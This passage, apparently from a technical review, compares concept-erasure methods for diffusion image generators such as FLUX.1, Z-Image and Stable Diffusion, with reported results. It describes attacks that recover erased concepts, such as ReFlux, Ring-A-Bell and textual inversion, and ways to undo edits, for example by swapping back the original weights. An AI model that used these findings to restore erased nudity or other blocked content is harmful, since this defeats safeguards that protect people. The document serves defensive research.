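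Other groups trained one backbone from scratch with different encoders. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* compared two Imagen models of the same size, and the one with T5-XXL matched prompts better than the one with CLIP in all 11 categories of the difficult test. *DiT-Air* (2025) compared three kinds of encoder in one transformer design and got the opposite result. A bidirectional CLIP, whose positions can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, beat T5-XXL and an LLM on most measures, though the LLM did best on GenEval. The CLIP and the LLM were in-house models, so their training may explain some of this. Still, the result suggests that CLIP's reputation for shallow reading is partly due to its causal mask and small size.

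The most careful comparison of this kind is still the one by Wang, Ge and colleagues, who trained 27 generators. Scores differed more among the decoder LLMs than between T5-XXL and CLIP. Using only the last layer, a version of Gemma 2 tuned to produce text embeddings scored 0.737, while a similarly tuned Qwen2 scored 0.482, well below CLIP. Averaging the layers raised the tuned Gemma 2 to 0.789, the best result in the study. Knowing that a generator uses a decoder LLM is therefore not enough to predict how it behaves. Wang, Ge and colleagues also note that the guidance scale may matter more than the choice of encoder, which is why they fixed it at 7.0.

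These studies support only the conclusion that a better encoder makes an unedited generator follow more kinds of prompt, including some that lead to a concept without naming it. None of them erased a concept, so they don't show whether an edit would catch fewer of those prompts when the encoder is better.

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs one backbone, several encoders, one erasure method and one fixed set of prompts. The set-up of Wang, Ge and colleagues would work well because a single added layer converts each encoder's vectors to the same width, and nothing else in the U-Net has to change. It would be sensible to train four generators, one with CLIP, one with T5-XXL, and two with Qwen2-7B, using its last layer in one and the average of all its layers in the other. Each generator in their set-up took about seven days to train on 32 GPUs, or roughly 5,400 GPU-hours,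 so all four would take about 21,500.

Controlling the training captions would make the results much easier to interpret. If every caption is in English and a generator draws Van Gogh's style from his Chinese name, the link must have come from the encoder. To test a factual link, the researchers could remove every caption that mentions the 1889 Paris fair, so that the backbone could not learn from the captions that the fair and the Eiffel Tower go together. Descriptions such as "a tall iron lattice tower" would serve as the contrast, since the backbone can learn from pictures alone that they fit the tower.

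The erasure itself needs more care than running the same program four times. Equal training might remove a concept thoroughly from one generator and barely touch it in another, and the difference would then look like leakage. The researchers should instead train each edit, on the concept's English name only, until all four generators draw the named concept equally often, say in 10% of images. They could then test four kinds of prompt on each generator:

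- the concept's name in new sentences
- synonyms and paraphrases
- translations, including some into languages with another script
- descriptions and facts that leave the name out, scored separately

All prompts should fit within CLIP's 77 positions, and none should be tuned against any of the encoders. Using two judges and having people check a sample would guard against the kind of disagreement seen between NudeNet and LlavaGuard.

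The comparison also needs each generator's results on the same prompts before the edit. Suppose the CLIP generator draws the tower from 20% of the fact prompts before the erasure and 5% after it, while the Qwen2 generator goes from 80% to 20%. Both edits leave a quarter of the original rate, so the Qwen2 encoder lets more prompts produce the tower without making it harder to erase. If the Qwen2 generator went from 80% to 60% instead, the edit would have missed most of the prompts that the encoder links to the tower, and the case against language-model encoders would be strong. Either result would worry someone trying to keep the tower out of pictures, but only the second calls for a new erasure method.

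Stable Diffusion 3 would allow an easier first test because its backbone already works with or without T5. A researcher could erase a concept with all three encoders switched on, then run the indirect prompts on both the original and edited generators, first with T5's vectors and then with zeros in their place. This would measure what T5 adds to CLIP in a transformer backbone, which the U-Net experiment cannot do, but it would leave decoder LLMs untested.

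## Erasing a concept in the image backbone

If the backbone cannot draw a concept, no prompt can bring it back, however much information the text encoder has about it. *Z-Image* gives the example of "squirrel fish" (松鼠鳜鱼), a Chinese fish dish that a generator may draw as a mixture of a squirrel and a fish if it was trained without images of the dish. The training text of Z-Image's encoder, Qwen3-4B, very probably covers the dish, but this does not help a backbone that never learned what the dish looks like.

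Removing a concept from the backbone this completely would stop synonyms, translations and descriptions from producing it. Existing methods for FLUX.1 and Z-Image fall short of this because they mostly change how the backbone uses the text.

### Why edits to cross-attention do not carry over

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the matrices that turn token vectors into keys and values are used for nothing else. ESD-x, UCE and MACE rely on this separation to change how the U-Net responds to the vectors for "Van Gogh" while leaving most of the weights that generate the image unchanged.

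FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers for UCE to edit. UCE could edit the text matrices in the dual-stream blocks instead, but it calculates its new matrices from the text encoder's output vectors, and joint attention has already changed those vectors after the first block. In the single-stream blocks, text and image tokens go through the same matrices, so an edit aimed at a word also disturbs the picture.

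Fan and colleagues ported the older methods to FLUX.1 [dev] and ran the 4,703 inappropriate prompts from the ESD experiments. A detector found 605 exposed body parts in the original generator's images, 506 after ESD-x and 312 after ESD-u. ESD-u therefore reduced detections by 48%, compared with 83% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### EraseAnything and EraseAnything++

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025) presented EraseAnything as the first erasure method designed for this kind of generator. EraseAnything++ (Fan and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, uses the same training losses for images but balances them in a new way.

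Both versions train a LoRA, a small trainable addition to a frozen weight matrix. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which describes EraseAnything as an earlier method, the LoRA is added to the matrices that produce the text tokens' queries and keys in the dual-stream blocks, but not to those that produce their values. The edit therefore mainly changes how strongly tokens attend to each other. It has much less effect on what a text token passes on when another token attends to it.

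Two losses do the erasing. One is the ESD objective with velocities in place of noise, at a strength of η = 2. The other is a penalty on attention to the concept's tokens:

L_attn = Σ W[:, :, idx], summed over the positions idx of the concept's tokens

W is the joint attention matrix. If the concept is "nude", the penalty adds up the columns for that word over all attention heads, and training pushes the sum towards zero. Zeroing these columns during generation fails if the prompt misspells the word. The penalty instead changes the model's weights, so it can also affect tokens with similar vectors.

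If the concept's word always stood in the same place, the LoRA could learn to suppress that position, whatever word occupied it. Fan and colleagues therefore shuffle the words of each training prompt at random. They argue that T5 and the backbone tolerate changes in word order. This is less true of prompts like "a dog chasing a man", where the order determines who chases whom, but erasing "nude" rarely depends on such relations. Shuffling probably also helps because T5's vector for a word depends on the words around it, so each new order gives the LoRA a slightly different vector for "nude".

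Two more losses protect everything else. With the prompt "a nude girl", the first keeps the backbone's velocity for "girl" the same as before the edit. The second is a contrastive loss on attention maps. The program makes four copies of the prompt, replacing "nude" with a synonym such as "naked" in one and with unrelated words proposed by GPT-4o in the other three. It runs each copy through the backbone and records the attention maps from the early, noisy steps, which settle the layout of the picture. Training moves the map for "nude" away from the map for "naked" and towards the maps for the unrelated words. The backbone should then treat "nude" as if it were a harmless word.

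Erasing and protecting often pull the weights in opposite directions. EraseAnything alternates between the two. EraseAnything++ instead looks at each step for the update that erases most while the preservation loss grows no faster than a tolerance ε. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasure loss and g_p the gradient of the preservation loss. If g_p · g_e is at least −ε, the update follows g_e. Otherwise it follows

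d = g_e + λ · g_p, with λ = (−g_p · g_e − ε) / ‖g_p‖²

Suppose g_e = (3, −1), g_p = (0, 1) and ε = 0.2. A step along g_e would raise the preservation loss at a rate of 1, five times the tolerance. Then λ = (1 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.8, so d = (3, −0.2). The update keeps the erasing component at 3 and cuts the harmful one from 1 to 0.2. To save time, the program estimates λ from recent changes in the preservation loss instead of computing both gradients separately. When Fan and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 0.2, the number of detected body parts fell from 236 to 160, but image quality got somewhat worse.

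### Which parts answer a weakness of T5

The transformer makes the ESD objective, the attention penalty and the choice of matrices necessary, so they would be needed with any encoder. The contrastive loss is needed because the nearest-word search fails with T5. Its synonyms come from a language toolkit and its unrelated words from GPT-4o, and it compares attention maps inside the backbone instead of T5's vectors.

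Fan and colleagues tested these substitutes by changing one at a time and counting exposed body parts on the same 4,703 prompts.

| Variant of EraseAnything++ | Body parts detected | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit synonyms, unrelated words from GPT-4o (default) | 182 | 21.67 |
| Unrelated words from Qwen2.5-1.5B | 190 | 22.26 |
| Unrelated words drawn at random from T5's vocabulary | 191 | 22.95 |
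| No unrelated words | 181 | 23.08 |
| No synonyms | 251 | 21.72 |

The synonyms account for nearly all the difference in erasure. Unrelated words help preserve image quality, and those picked by a language model work better than random ones, but they barely affect how much nudity remains. The method therefore handles untrained wordings with an ordinary list of synonyms, which has the limits of any such list.

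### Results on FLUX.1

Fan and colleagues count armpits, bellies and feet as exposed body parts, though pictures of clothed people often show them. These three make up 377 of the 605 detections in the original generator's images. The last column below counts only buttocks, female and male breasts, and genitals.

| Method on FLUX.1 [dev] | All detections | Buttocks, breasts and genitals |
|---|---|---|
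| None (original generator) | 605 | 228 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 199 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 107 |
| MACE | 256 | 112 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 76 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 58 |
| UCE | 173 | 58 |

UCE and EraseAnything++ did equally well on explicit detections, although UCE seems better in the full count. UCE also damaged ordinary images far more, with an FID of 30.71 against 21.67. EraseAnything++ removed about three quarters of the explicit detections. The prompts often don't mention nudity, so the edit must reach beyond the trained word to some extent, but Fan and colleagues do not report separate figures for prompts that mention nudity and prompts that don't.

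One test of synonyms covered ten concrete things, such as soccer, ten abstractions, and ten relationships, such as a kiss. For the concrete things, UCE and EraseAnything++ both scored 12.4 (lower is better) when the prompt used the erased name. With synonyms, UCE scored 27.5, MACE 19.7 and EraseAnything++ 18.6. EraseAnything++ extends to synonyms much better than UCE, but synonyms still evoke the concept more than the name does.

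It is hard to say how much of the concept a score of 18.6 represents. Fan and colleagues call these figures classification accuracies in percent, yet categories that the edit should not affect score only 26.9. A usable generator would produce recognisable pictures of everyday things much more than a quarter of the time, so the figures are probably CLIP similarity scores, which rarely approach zero. Fan and colleagues also give no score for the original generator with synonyms.

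### A worked example: the jockey's horse

If an edit completely suppresses attention to "horse" in the prompt "a jockey on a horse at a racetrack", the image patch where the horse's body would go has to take its text content from other tokens. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the patch attends only to "horse", "jockey" and "racetrack" before the edit, with scores of 3, 2 and 1. The value vectors of these words contain 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 units of "horse".

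| Token | Weight before | Horse content before | Weight after | Horse content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "horse" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| "jockey" | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| "racetrack" | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

Attention weights have to add up to one, so suppressing "horse" triples the weight on "jockey". The "jockey" token then brings in more horse content than before, and the patch still receives a third of the horse content.

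In FLUX.1, every position in the prompt could hold some of this remaining content, since T5 has no causal mask. The vectors for "jockey", "racetrack", "on" and the end marker can all contain information from "horse" before they reach the backbone. The attention penalty cannot remove that information, but it does reduce further mixing inside the backbone, because the penalised column covers attention to "horse" from both text tokens and image patches. FLUX.1 also receives a pooled CLIP vector, which bypasses attention and therefore the penalty.

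With CLIP, the mask keeps the word "horse" out of the vector for "jockey", which comes earlier, but the vectors for "at", "racetrack", the end marker and the padding can contain it. *MACE* (2024) shows that in CLIP generators, the information left in other words can be enough to generate a concept. Its method therefore first recalculates the cross-attention matrices so that other words stop evoking the concept. *TRCE* (2025) gives the example of "a photo of a woman without clothes" on Stable Diffusion 1.4. No word in the prompt names nudity, but the end-of-text positions still carry it, and setting the attention to all of those positions to zero removed the nudity.

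Kaplan and colleagues found that in T5 the information about most named objects stays in their own tokens, so the word "horse" may leave little trace in other tokens. But "jockey" would still evoke a horse, and the attention penalty can't be applied to the prompt "a jockey at a racetrack" because there is no column for "horse". The main weakness of suppressing attention by token position is that training needs a word that names the concept, and an indirect description doesn't contain one.

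### Z-Erase and single-stream generators

Z-Image has only single-stream blocks, apart from a few small layers at the start, so text and image tokens share all the main attention matrices. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning these matrices to erase a concept turned the pictures into noise, even when limited to a single layer. Training the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, avoided this problem but hardly erased anything.

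Their solution is to apply the LoRA to text tokens only:

H′ = H · W + S · H · ΔW

H stacks the vectors of the image and text tokens, W is the frozen shared matrix, and ΔW is the LoRA. S is 0 for image tokens and 1 for text tokens, so image tokens still go through W, while text tokens go through W + ΔW. This gives Z-Image separate weights for text tokens, as FLUX.1 has in its dual-stream blocks.

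Training uses the ESD objective, the attention penalty with shuffled words, and a preservation loss on unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. It does not use a contrastive loss or a list of synonyms, although synonyms made the largest difference in the EraseAnything++ experiments.

On the 4,703 inappropriate prompts, Z-Erase reduced the number of exposed body parts from 649 to 161 on Z-Image Turbo, a fast version of the model, and the number of violent images from 1,086 to 324. The attention penalty helped, but it was less effective without the ESD objective. Training with all losses except the penalty left 235 exposed body parts, while training with only the penalty and the preservation loss left 314.

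Z-Erase's results for ordinary objects are much weaker than the paper's summary score suggests. Jiang and colleagues erased ten things, including a church, a cat and a pizza, and calculated each method's summary score by subtracting the CLIP score for the erased things from the CLIP score for unrelated ones. Z-Erase's summary score should be 28.9 − 23.1 = 5.8, but their table prints 7.4. They leave the summary score for the unedited Z-Image blank, but its CLIP scores give 32.1 − 24.7 = 7.4. By this measure, the edit harmed unrelated things (a drop of 3.2) more than it suppressed the erased ones (a drop of 1.6). Z-Erase did better with painters' styles, where the CLIP score for erased styles fell from 33.6 to 26.1 and the score for other concepts fell only from 27.6 to 26.9.

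Jiang and colleagues do not name the text encoder, but Z-Image uses Qwen3-4B. This makes Z-Erase one of the few erasure methods tested with a decoder LLM encoder, but the tests show little about how well an edit holds when the wording changes. The prompts always contain the erased name, in the form "A photo of [Entity]" for objects and "An art in the style of [Artistic Style]" for painters. None uses a synonym, paraphrase or translation, although the encoder handles Chinese as well as English.

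Only the prompts for nudity and violence often leave the concept unnamed, and the large reductions on them are encouraging. Simply deleting a word's attention column in Z-Image fails for the misspellings "Applee" and "Eiffle", as it did in FLUX.1 for "Nikke".

### Newer training methods and untrained wordings

Several recent methods for the same family of generators use no penalty on token positions. *FlowErase-RL* treats erasure as optimising a reward. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) removes several concepts at once through on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher on samples the model itself generated. *GEM* trains by contrasting velocities.

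A reward for the finished picture can penalise a horse whether the prompt said "horse" or "jockey", so a developer can train on prompts that don't name the concept. But if every training prompt contains "horse", the generator learns to avoid drawing a horse in response to that word, and any effect on "jockey" depends on how similarly the backbone treats the two words. Distillation depends on its prompts in the same way. *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* (2026), a method for FLUX.1 [dev], uses ten training prompts for each concept, written by GPT-5, which is told to include the concept's name in each one.

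*FlowErase-OPD* describes DVE, a method that needs no training. DVE computes a direction from the difference between the backbone's velocities for the concept and for an anchor. During generation, it corrects the velocity for the user's prompt only if that velocity points along this direction. The prompt "a tall iron lattice tower" should therefore trigger the correction whenever it moves the image towards the Eiffel Tower, even though it doesn't name the landmark. However, because DVE is applied during generation, it is easy to switch off.

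### Steering away from a concept or removing it

A generator that no longer draws a dog when asked for one may have lost the ability, or it may only have stopped responding to the word. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case destruction and the second avoidance. The difference matters for leakage because, if the edit only caused avoidance, a synonym or description may still produce a dog.

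They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing ten objects and three art styles. Besides using the plain name, they tried to bring each concept back in several ways:

- **Learned word.** Textual inversion optimises the vector of an invented word until the edited generator reproduces pictures of the concept.
- **Attack prompt.** UnlearnDiffAtk searches for tokens that bring the concept back.
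- **Head start.** The original generator runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited one finishes the picture.
- **Added noise.** The program adds extra noise after every step, so that the picture can wander further, and keeps the best of several attempts.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. In the last column, higher is better. Gradient ascent trains the generator to make the concept less likely. Task Vector first trains it to make the concept more likely, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

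| Method | Plain name | Learned word | Attack prompt | Head start, 5 steps | Head start, 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
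| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

When the prompt uses the concept's plain name, all seven methods seem to erase it almost perfectly. When the prompt uses the learned word instead, the concept returns in more than half of the images from UCE, ESD-x and RECE. These three methods edit only the cross-attention weights, so they leave the concept in the rest of the U-Net. With ESD-u, which trains the other layers, the concept still returns in about a third of the images.

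Lu and colleagues also had the generator fill in a masked part of a picture of the concept. The classifier recognised the concept 61.7% of the time even after gradient ascent, but it saw the whole picture, including the unmasked part, so this figure is weak evidence of what the generator can draw.

A learned word may also overstate how much of a concept survives erasure. A vector of 768 numbers, tuned on pictures of a dog, might produce something dog-like from fur, ears and snouts that the method did not erase. But the head-start and added-noise tests involve no tuning, and they divide the methods in much the same way.

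The study covers only a U-Net with CLIP, so applying its findings to newer generators is an inference. It is a strong inference because EraseAnything and Z-Erase resemble ESD-x in what they change. EraseAnything alters the queries and keys of text tokens, and Z-Erase freezes the path of the image tokens to keep the picture from collapsing. Neither method can do much to remove what the image side has learned to draw.

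Attacks on the edited generators support this. ReFlux, an attack designed for FLUX-type models, recovered nudity in 86.2% of cases after EraseAnything++ and in 42.8% after Z-Erase, compared with 96.8% for the unedited Z-Image Turbo. In Fan and colleagues' table, ESD-x did better than EraseAnything++ against Ring-A-Bell prompts (11.0% versus 22.9%) and MACE did slightly better against ReFlux (85.3%), although they write that EraseAnything++ has the lowest attack success rates under every attack they tried.

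### How permanent a backbone edit is

The usual argument for editing the backbone is that the edit stays when someone replaces the text encoder, but the edit is not permanent. The original weights of FLUX.1 [dev] and Z-Image Turbo are public, so erasure in a copy protects only people who use that copy. If the developer distributes the LoRA as a separate file, a user can leave it out. For FLUX.1, the developer can instead add the LoRA into the text matrices and publish only the result, so that the published copy doesn't contain the original matrices.

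This doesn't work for Z-Image, because adding ΔW to the shared matrix would also apply it to the image tokens and ruin the pictures. The developer therefore has to keep the original W for the image tokens. W was also the original text matrix, so a user can undo the edit exactly by sending the text tokens through it again. This follows from the formula and holds for any edit that separates text from image tokens in this way.

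In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the methods that removed more, namely gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO, resisted most attempts to recover the erased concept. They also damaged unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52% to 60% of images, against 70% to 75% for the other four methods. Some recovery was still possible. With a head start of ten steps, STEREO produced the erased concept in 21.2% of images, and Lu and colleagues show individual cases in which added noise brought back a concept after gradient ascent although the optimised attacks had failed.

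In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) mask neurons instead of fine-tuning the weights, and they report robust erasure on flow-matching models without loss of overall performance. When Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Z-Image Turbo, 376 of the 649 exposed body parts remained, more than twice as many as after their own method, Z-Erase. This is weak evidence against neuron masking in general, because Jiang and colleagues were testing a rival method and had to adapt it to a generator for which it was not designed.

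## Erasing a concept in the text encoder

A developer can erase a concept by editing the text encoder instead of changing how the backbone uses the text. The backbone then receives different vectors. For example, an edited encoder can give "a painting by Van Gogh" roughly the vectors that the original gave "a painting", so the backbone draws a painting in no particular style. Because the backbone keeps everything it has learned, the erasure works only for prompts whose vectors the edit changes enough, and only if no other encoder in the generator supplies the concept.

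### A single point of control in CLIP

The case for editing the encoder began with a search for the parts of Stable Diffusion that control styles and objects. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing. They gave the generator a prompt containing "Van Gogh", then added random noise to the input vectors of his name, so that the picture lost his style. They kept the noise but copied one component's internal state from the undisturbed run, to test whether that was enough to restore the style.

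Many components of the U-Net could restore a picture, and they differed between styles, objects, colours and actions. CLIP's text encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer, but only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the name had this effect. Basu and colleagues contrast this with language models, where earlier research had located factual knowledge mainly in the middle feed-forward layers.

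The finding may mean only that the first layer is the last place where one position controls all the others, not that it stores Van Gogh's style. Positions after the name, including the end marker, copy information from the name at every layer. Restoring the name's state in the first layer lets the later layers rebuild those positions correctly. Restoring it in the seventh layer may come too late, because the end marker has already absorbed the noise. This loss of control would also explain why edits to any of the later layers had no effect on the pictures.

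Diff-QuickFix, the method that Basu and colleagues built on this finding, changes only the output matrix W of that first layer. Let k be the vector that W receives for "Van Gogh", and v the output that the original W gives for an anchor such as "painting". The new W minimises

‖W · k − v‖² + λ · ‖W − W_old‖²

summed over all the pairs of concept and anchor. The second term keeps W close to its old value. With one pair, and k of length 1, the solution gives

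W_new · k = (v + λ · W_old · k) / (1 + λ)

If λ were 0.1, the output for "Van Gogh" would be 91% the anchor's and 9% the original. Another vector with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to k would receive 30% of the shift. Diff-QuickFix therefore affects other wordings only as far as their vectors at this early layer resemble the name's, and edits to cross-attention have the same limit. The formula needs no training and can be computed in less than a second. When Basu and colleagues removed the styles of 50 artists at once, the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

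They also tried a few rewordings and judged the results from example pictures. After they erased Van Gogh, the edit held for most of them, including "Dutch artist with one ear" and the misspelling "van gog". The prompt "Starry night painting" still brought the style back. Basu and colleagues point out that this prompt shares no tokens with "Van Gogh", but neither does "Dutch artist with one ear". The original generator may link the painting's title to its look much more strongly than it links the description of the man to his style, leaving less to erase in the second case. In another test, they mapped the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, but prompts about Paris scenery still produced the Eiffel Tower.

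The single point of control is also specific to early Stable Diffusion. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on Stable Diffusion XL, which has two CLIP encoders, and on DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They found no such state in either model, only in generators whose sole text encoder is a single CLIP encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 both combine CLIP with T5, so this finding gives no reason to expect an edit to one early layer to work in them.

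### Training the first block against the last

Diff-QuickFix does well on styles and objects but less well on nudity. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tested it on 931 inappropriate prompts. The share of images with nudity fell from 24.81% to 7.09%, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. They then trained the first block until its output for nudity words pointed in random directions. This reduced the share of images with nudity to 0.75%, but the CLIP score fell to 0.187. Their explanation is that the early layers hold basic features that many words share, so scrambling them for one concept also scrambles them for others.

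Their own method, HiRM, still changes only the first block but measures the loss at the last one, where the encoder has combined the basic features into the meaning of the prompt:

L = (1/T) · Σ ‖h_t − c · r_t‖²

Here h_t is the last block's vector at position t, T is the number of positions, r_t is a target vector and c scales it. In HiRM-R, r_t is a random direction. In HiRM-S, it is the vector of a harmless concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Nudity has no obvious broader concept of this kind, so Lee and colleagues compute a target by taking the vectors of a prompt about nudity and subtracting the average difference between the vectors of pairs of prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment".

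With the loss at the last block, HiRM-R left nudity in 2.47% of images from the same 931 prompts and kept the CLIP score at 0.301. HiRM's advantage over Diff-QuickFix was largest against attacks. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the MMA prompts produced nudity in 67.90% of images before any edit, 21.20% after Diff-QuickFix and 3.30% after HiRM-S. The two methods did about equally well on styles and objects.

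Lee and colleagues also ran two of the recovery tests that Lu, Kriplani and colleagues designed to check whether a generator still contains a concept. When the original generator ran the first five steps and the HiRM-S version finished the picture, the erased concept appeared in 9.4% of images, compared with 42.7% for UCE. In the second test, which adds noise, the figures were 7.0% and 21.9%. HiRM-S scores much like the methods that seemed to have removed a concept from the backbone. But HiRM doesn't change the U-Net, so the U-Net must still be able to draw the concept. A low score on these two tests may therefore show only that the edited text encoder steers an unfinished picture away from the concept.

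### What an edit to CLIP can show about FLUX.1

FLUX.1 takes its token vectors from T5 and only one pooled vector from CLIP. Lee and colleagues loaded their edited CLIP encoder into FLUX.1 [dev], left T5 unchanged, and compared the result with edits to the backbone. The table shows the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity. The Ring-A-Bell column uses the set with the shortest prompts, and the last column uses the 4,703 inappropriate user-written prompts from the ESD experiments.

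| Edit to FLUX.1 [dev] | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | Users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.42 | 25.40 | 4.49 |
| Diff-QuickFix (CLIP) | 57.89 | 12.20 | 4.44 |
| HiRM-R (CLIP) | 37.89 | 9.70 | 3.23 |
| ESD (backbone) | 41.05 | 7.10 | 2.93 |
| EraseAnything (backbone) | 29.47 | 6.60 | 2.64 |
| ESD and HiRM-R | 12.63 | 3.30 | 2.51 |
| EraseAnything and HiRM-R | 3.16 | 2.50 | 1.57 |

The drop from 88.42% to 37.89% shows that the pooled vector considerably influences whether FLUX.1 draws nudity. It isn't evidence that the edit changed what T5 conveys, because T5 produced exactly the same vectors as before.

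HiRM-R left 43% of the original nudity rate on Ring-A-Bell and 38% on MMA, but 72% on the users' prompts. Attack tools built the first two sets for generators that use CLIP, so editing CLIP should weaken those prompts most. Most of the nudity survives on ordinary users' prompts, presumably because T5 still conveys it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that transfer is a particular strength of HiRM, since Diff-QuickFix transferred poorly. The experiment lacks a control in which an unedited FLUX.1 receives the pooled vector of a neutral prompt, or zeros. The rate might fall just as far in that control, which would mean that HiRM only removes CLIP's influence on the generator.

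The last two rows are the more useful result for anyone protecting a FLUX.1 model. Editing the encoder and editing the backbone block different prompts, and the two edits together left less nudity than either did alone. But when Lee and colleagues added HiRM-R to Ablating Concepts, another backbone method, the MMA rate rose slightly, from 3.20% to 4.40%.

### Training against attacks

Two other methods retrain the CLIP encoder to withstand prompts optimised to bring a concept back. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which alternates between searching for tokens that make the edited generator predict what the original would have predicted for the concept, and training the generator towards the ESD target on those tokens. A direct version lowered the success of one attack on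 Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 73.24% for plain ESD to 43.48%, but FID worsened from 18.18 to 26.48. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a loss that keeps the predictions for a set of ordinary prompts unchanged. They also found that training the text encoder gave more robustness and less damage than training the U-Net, and that other generators could use the resulting encoder without further work. In the earlier tests with context words such as "jockey", AdvUnlearn also leaked less than half as often as ESD.

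*Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) describes DES, which calculates safe regions in the space of text vectors and trains the encoder to move the vectors of unsafe prompts into them. Farashah and colleagues report that DES trains in about 90 seconds, compared with about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn, but needs a lot of memory for its table of reference vectors.

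### Text Encoder Alignment

TEA, a method by Farashah and colleagues, trains the encoder until a classifier can no longer distinguish the vectors of forbidden prompts from those of harmless ones. It uses neither attack prompts nor a table of reference vectors.

The training data are pairs of prompts. For nudity, GPT-5.3 Instant wrote 50 explicit prompts and five harmless counterparts for each, making 250 pairs. One pair is "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden". The harmless prompt is the anchor, and it keeps the subject and setting so that the two differ mainly in nudity.

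The classifier, called the discriminator, is a small network with two layers. It takes the vector of a single token and returns D, its estimate of the probability that the token comes from an explicit prompt. Training alternates between two steps. The discriminator first learns to separate the two groups, and the encoder then changes its weights to reduce

L_adv = average of −log(1 − D) over the tokens of the explicit prompts

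Suppose D is 0.9 for the vector at "garden" in the explicit prompt, because attention has carried information there from "topless". The loss for this token is −log(0.1) = 2.30. Once the encoder has changed the vector so that the discriminator can only guess, D is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The program computes this loss for every real token in the prompt, including words unrelated to nudity.

With this loss alone, the encoder could also meet its target by giving all prompts similar vectors. A second loss prevents this by comparing each anchor token's new vector with the one from the original encoder:

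L_pres = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the tokens of the anchors

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the total loss is 0.5 · L_adv + 1.0 · L_pres. The choice of weights has a fairly small effect. Farashah and colleagues tested six settings, and the average attack success rate stayed below 2% in five of them. It reached 4.96% in the setting with the highest weight on the preservation loss and the lowest on the adversarial loss.

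The discriminator receives the anchors' vectors from the current encoder. When Farashah and colleagues used the original encoder's vectors instead, the discriminator soon separated the groups so easily that its output gave the encoder little useful guidance. Training uses no images and does not update the backbone, so it takes about five seconds on one GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, each of the three encoders has its own discriminator.

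### What the bound guarantees

Farashah and colleagues support the method with an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns models that have to work on data unlike their training data:

risk on concept prompts ≤ risk on anchor prompts + ½ · divergence

The risk is the average probability that a picture shows the concept. The divergence measures how well classifiers in a chosen family can separate the vectors of concept prompts from those of anchor prompts. It is twice the largest gap between the share of concept prompts and the share of anchor prompts that a single classifier flags, so it lies between 0 and 2.

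The proof relies on the backbone being frozen, which means the probability h that it draws the concept depends only on the vectors it receives. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, the test "h is greater than t" is itself a classifier, so the shares of the two groups that pass it can differ by at most half the divergence. The average of h over a group equals the integral of these shares over all thresholds, so the two averages also can't differ by more than half the divergence.

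If the anchors produce nudity in 1% of pictures and the divergence is 0.2, the concept prompts can produce it in at most 1% + 10% = 11%. A divergence of 0.2 means that the best classifier does little better than guessing, such as flagging 55% of concept prompts and 45% of anchors. If the classifier could separate the groups perfectly, the divergence would be 2 and the bound 101%, which would not limit how often the concept prompts produce nudity.

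The 11% is an average over the concept prompts that the developers have modelled. With 100 equally likely prompts, it could mean that every prompt produces nudity 11% of the time, or that 11 prompts always produce it. Paraphrases outside the modelled prompts have no weight in this average. If the developers haven't modelled them, a request for Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* or an explicit prompt in Chinese could produce a nude figure every time without violating the inequality.

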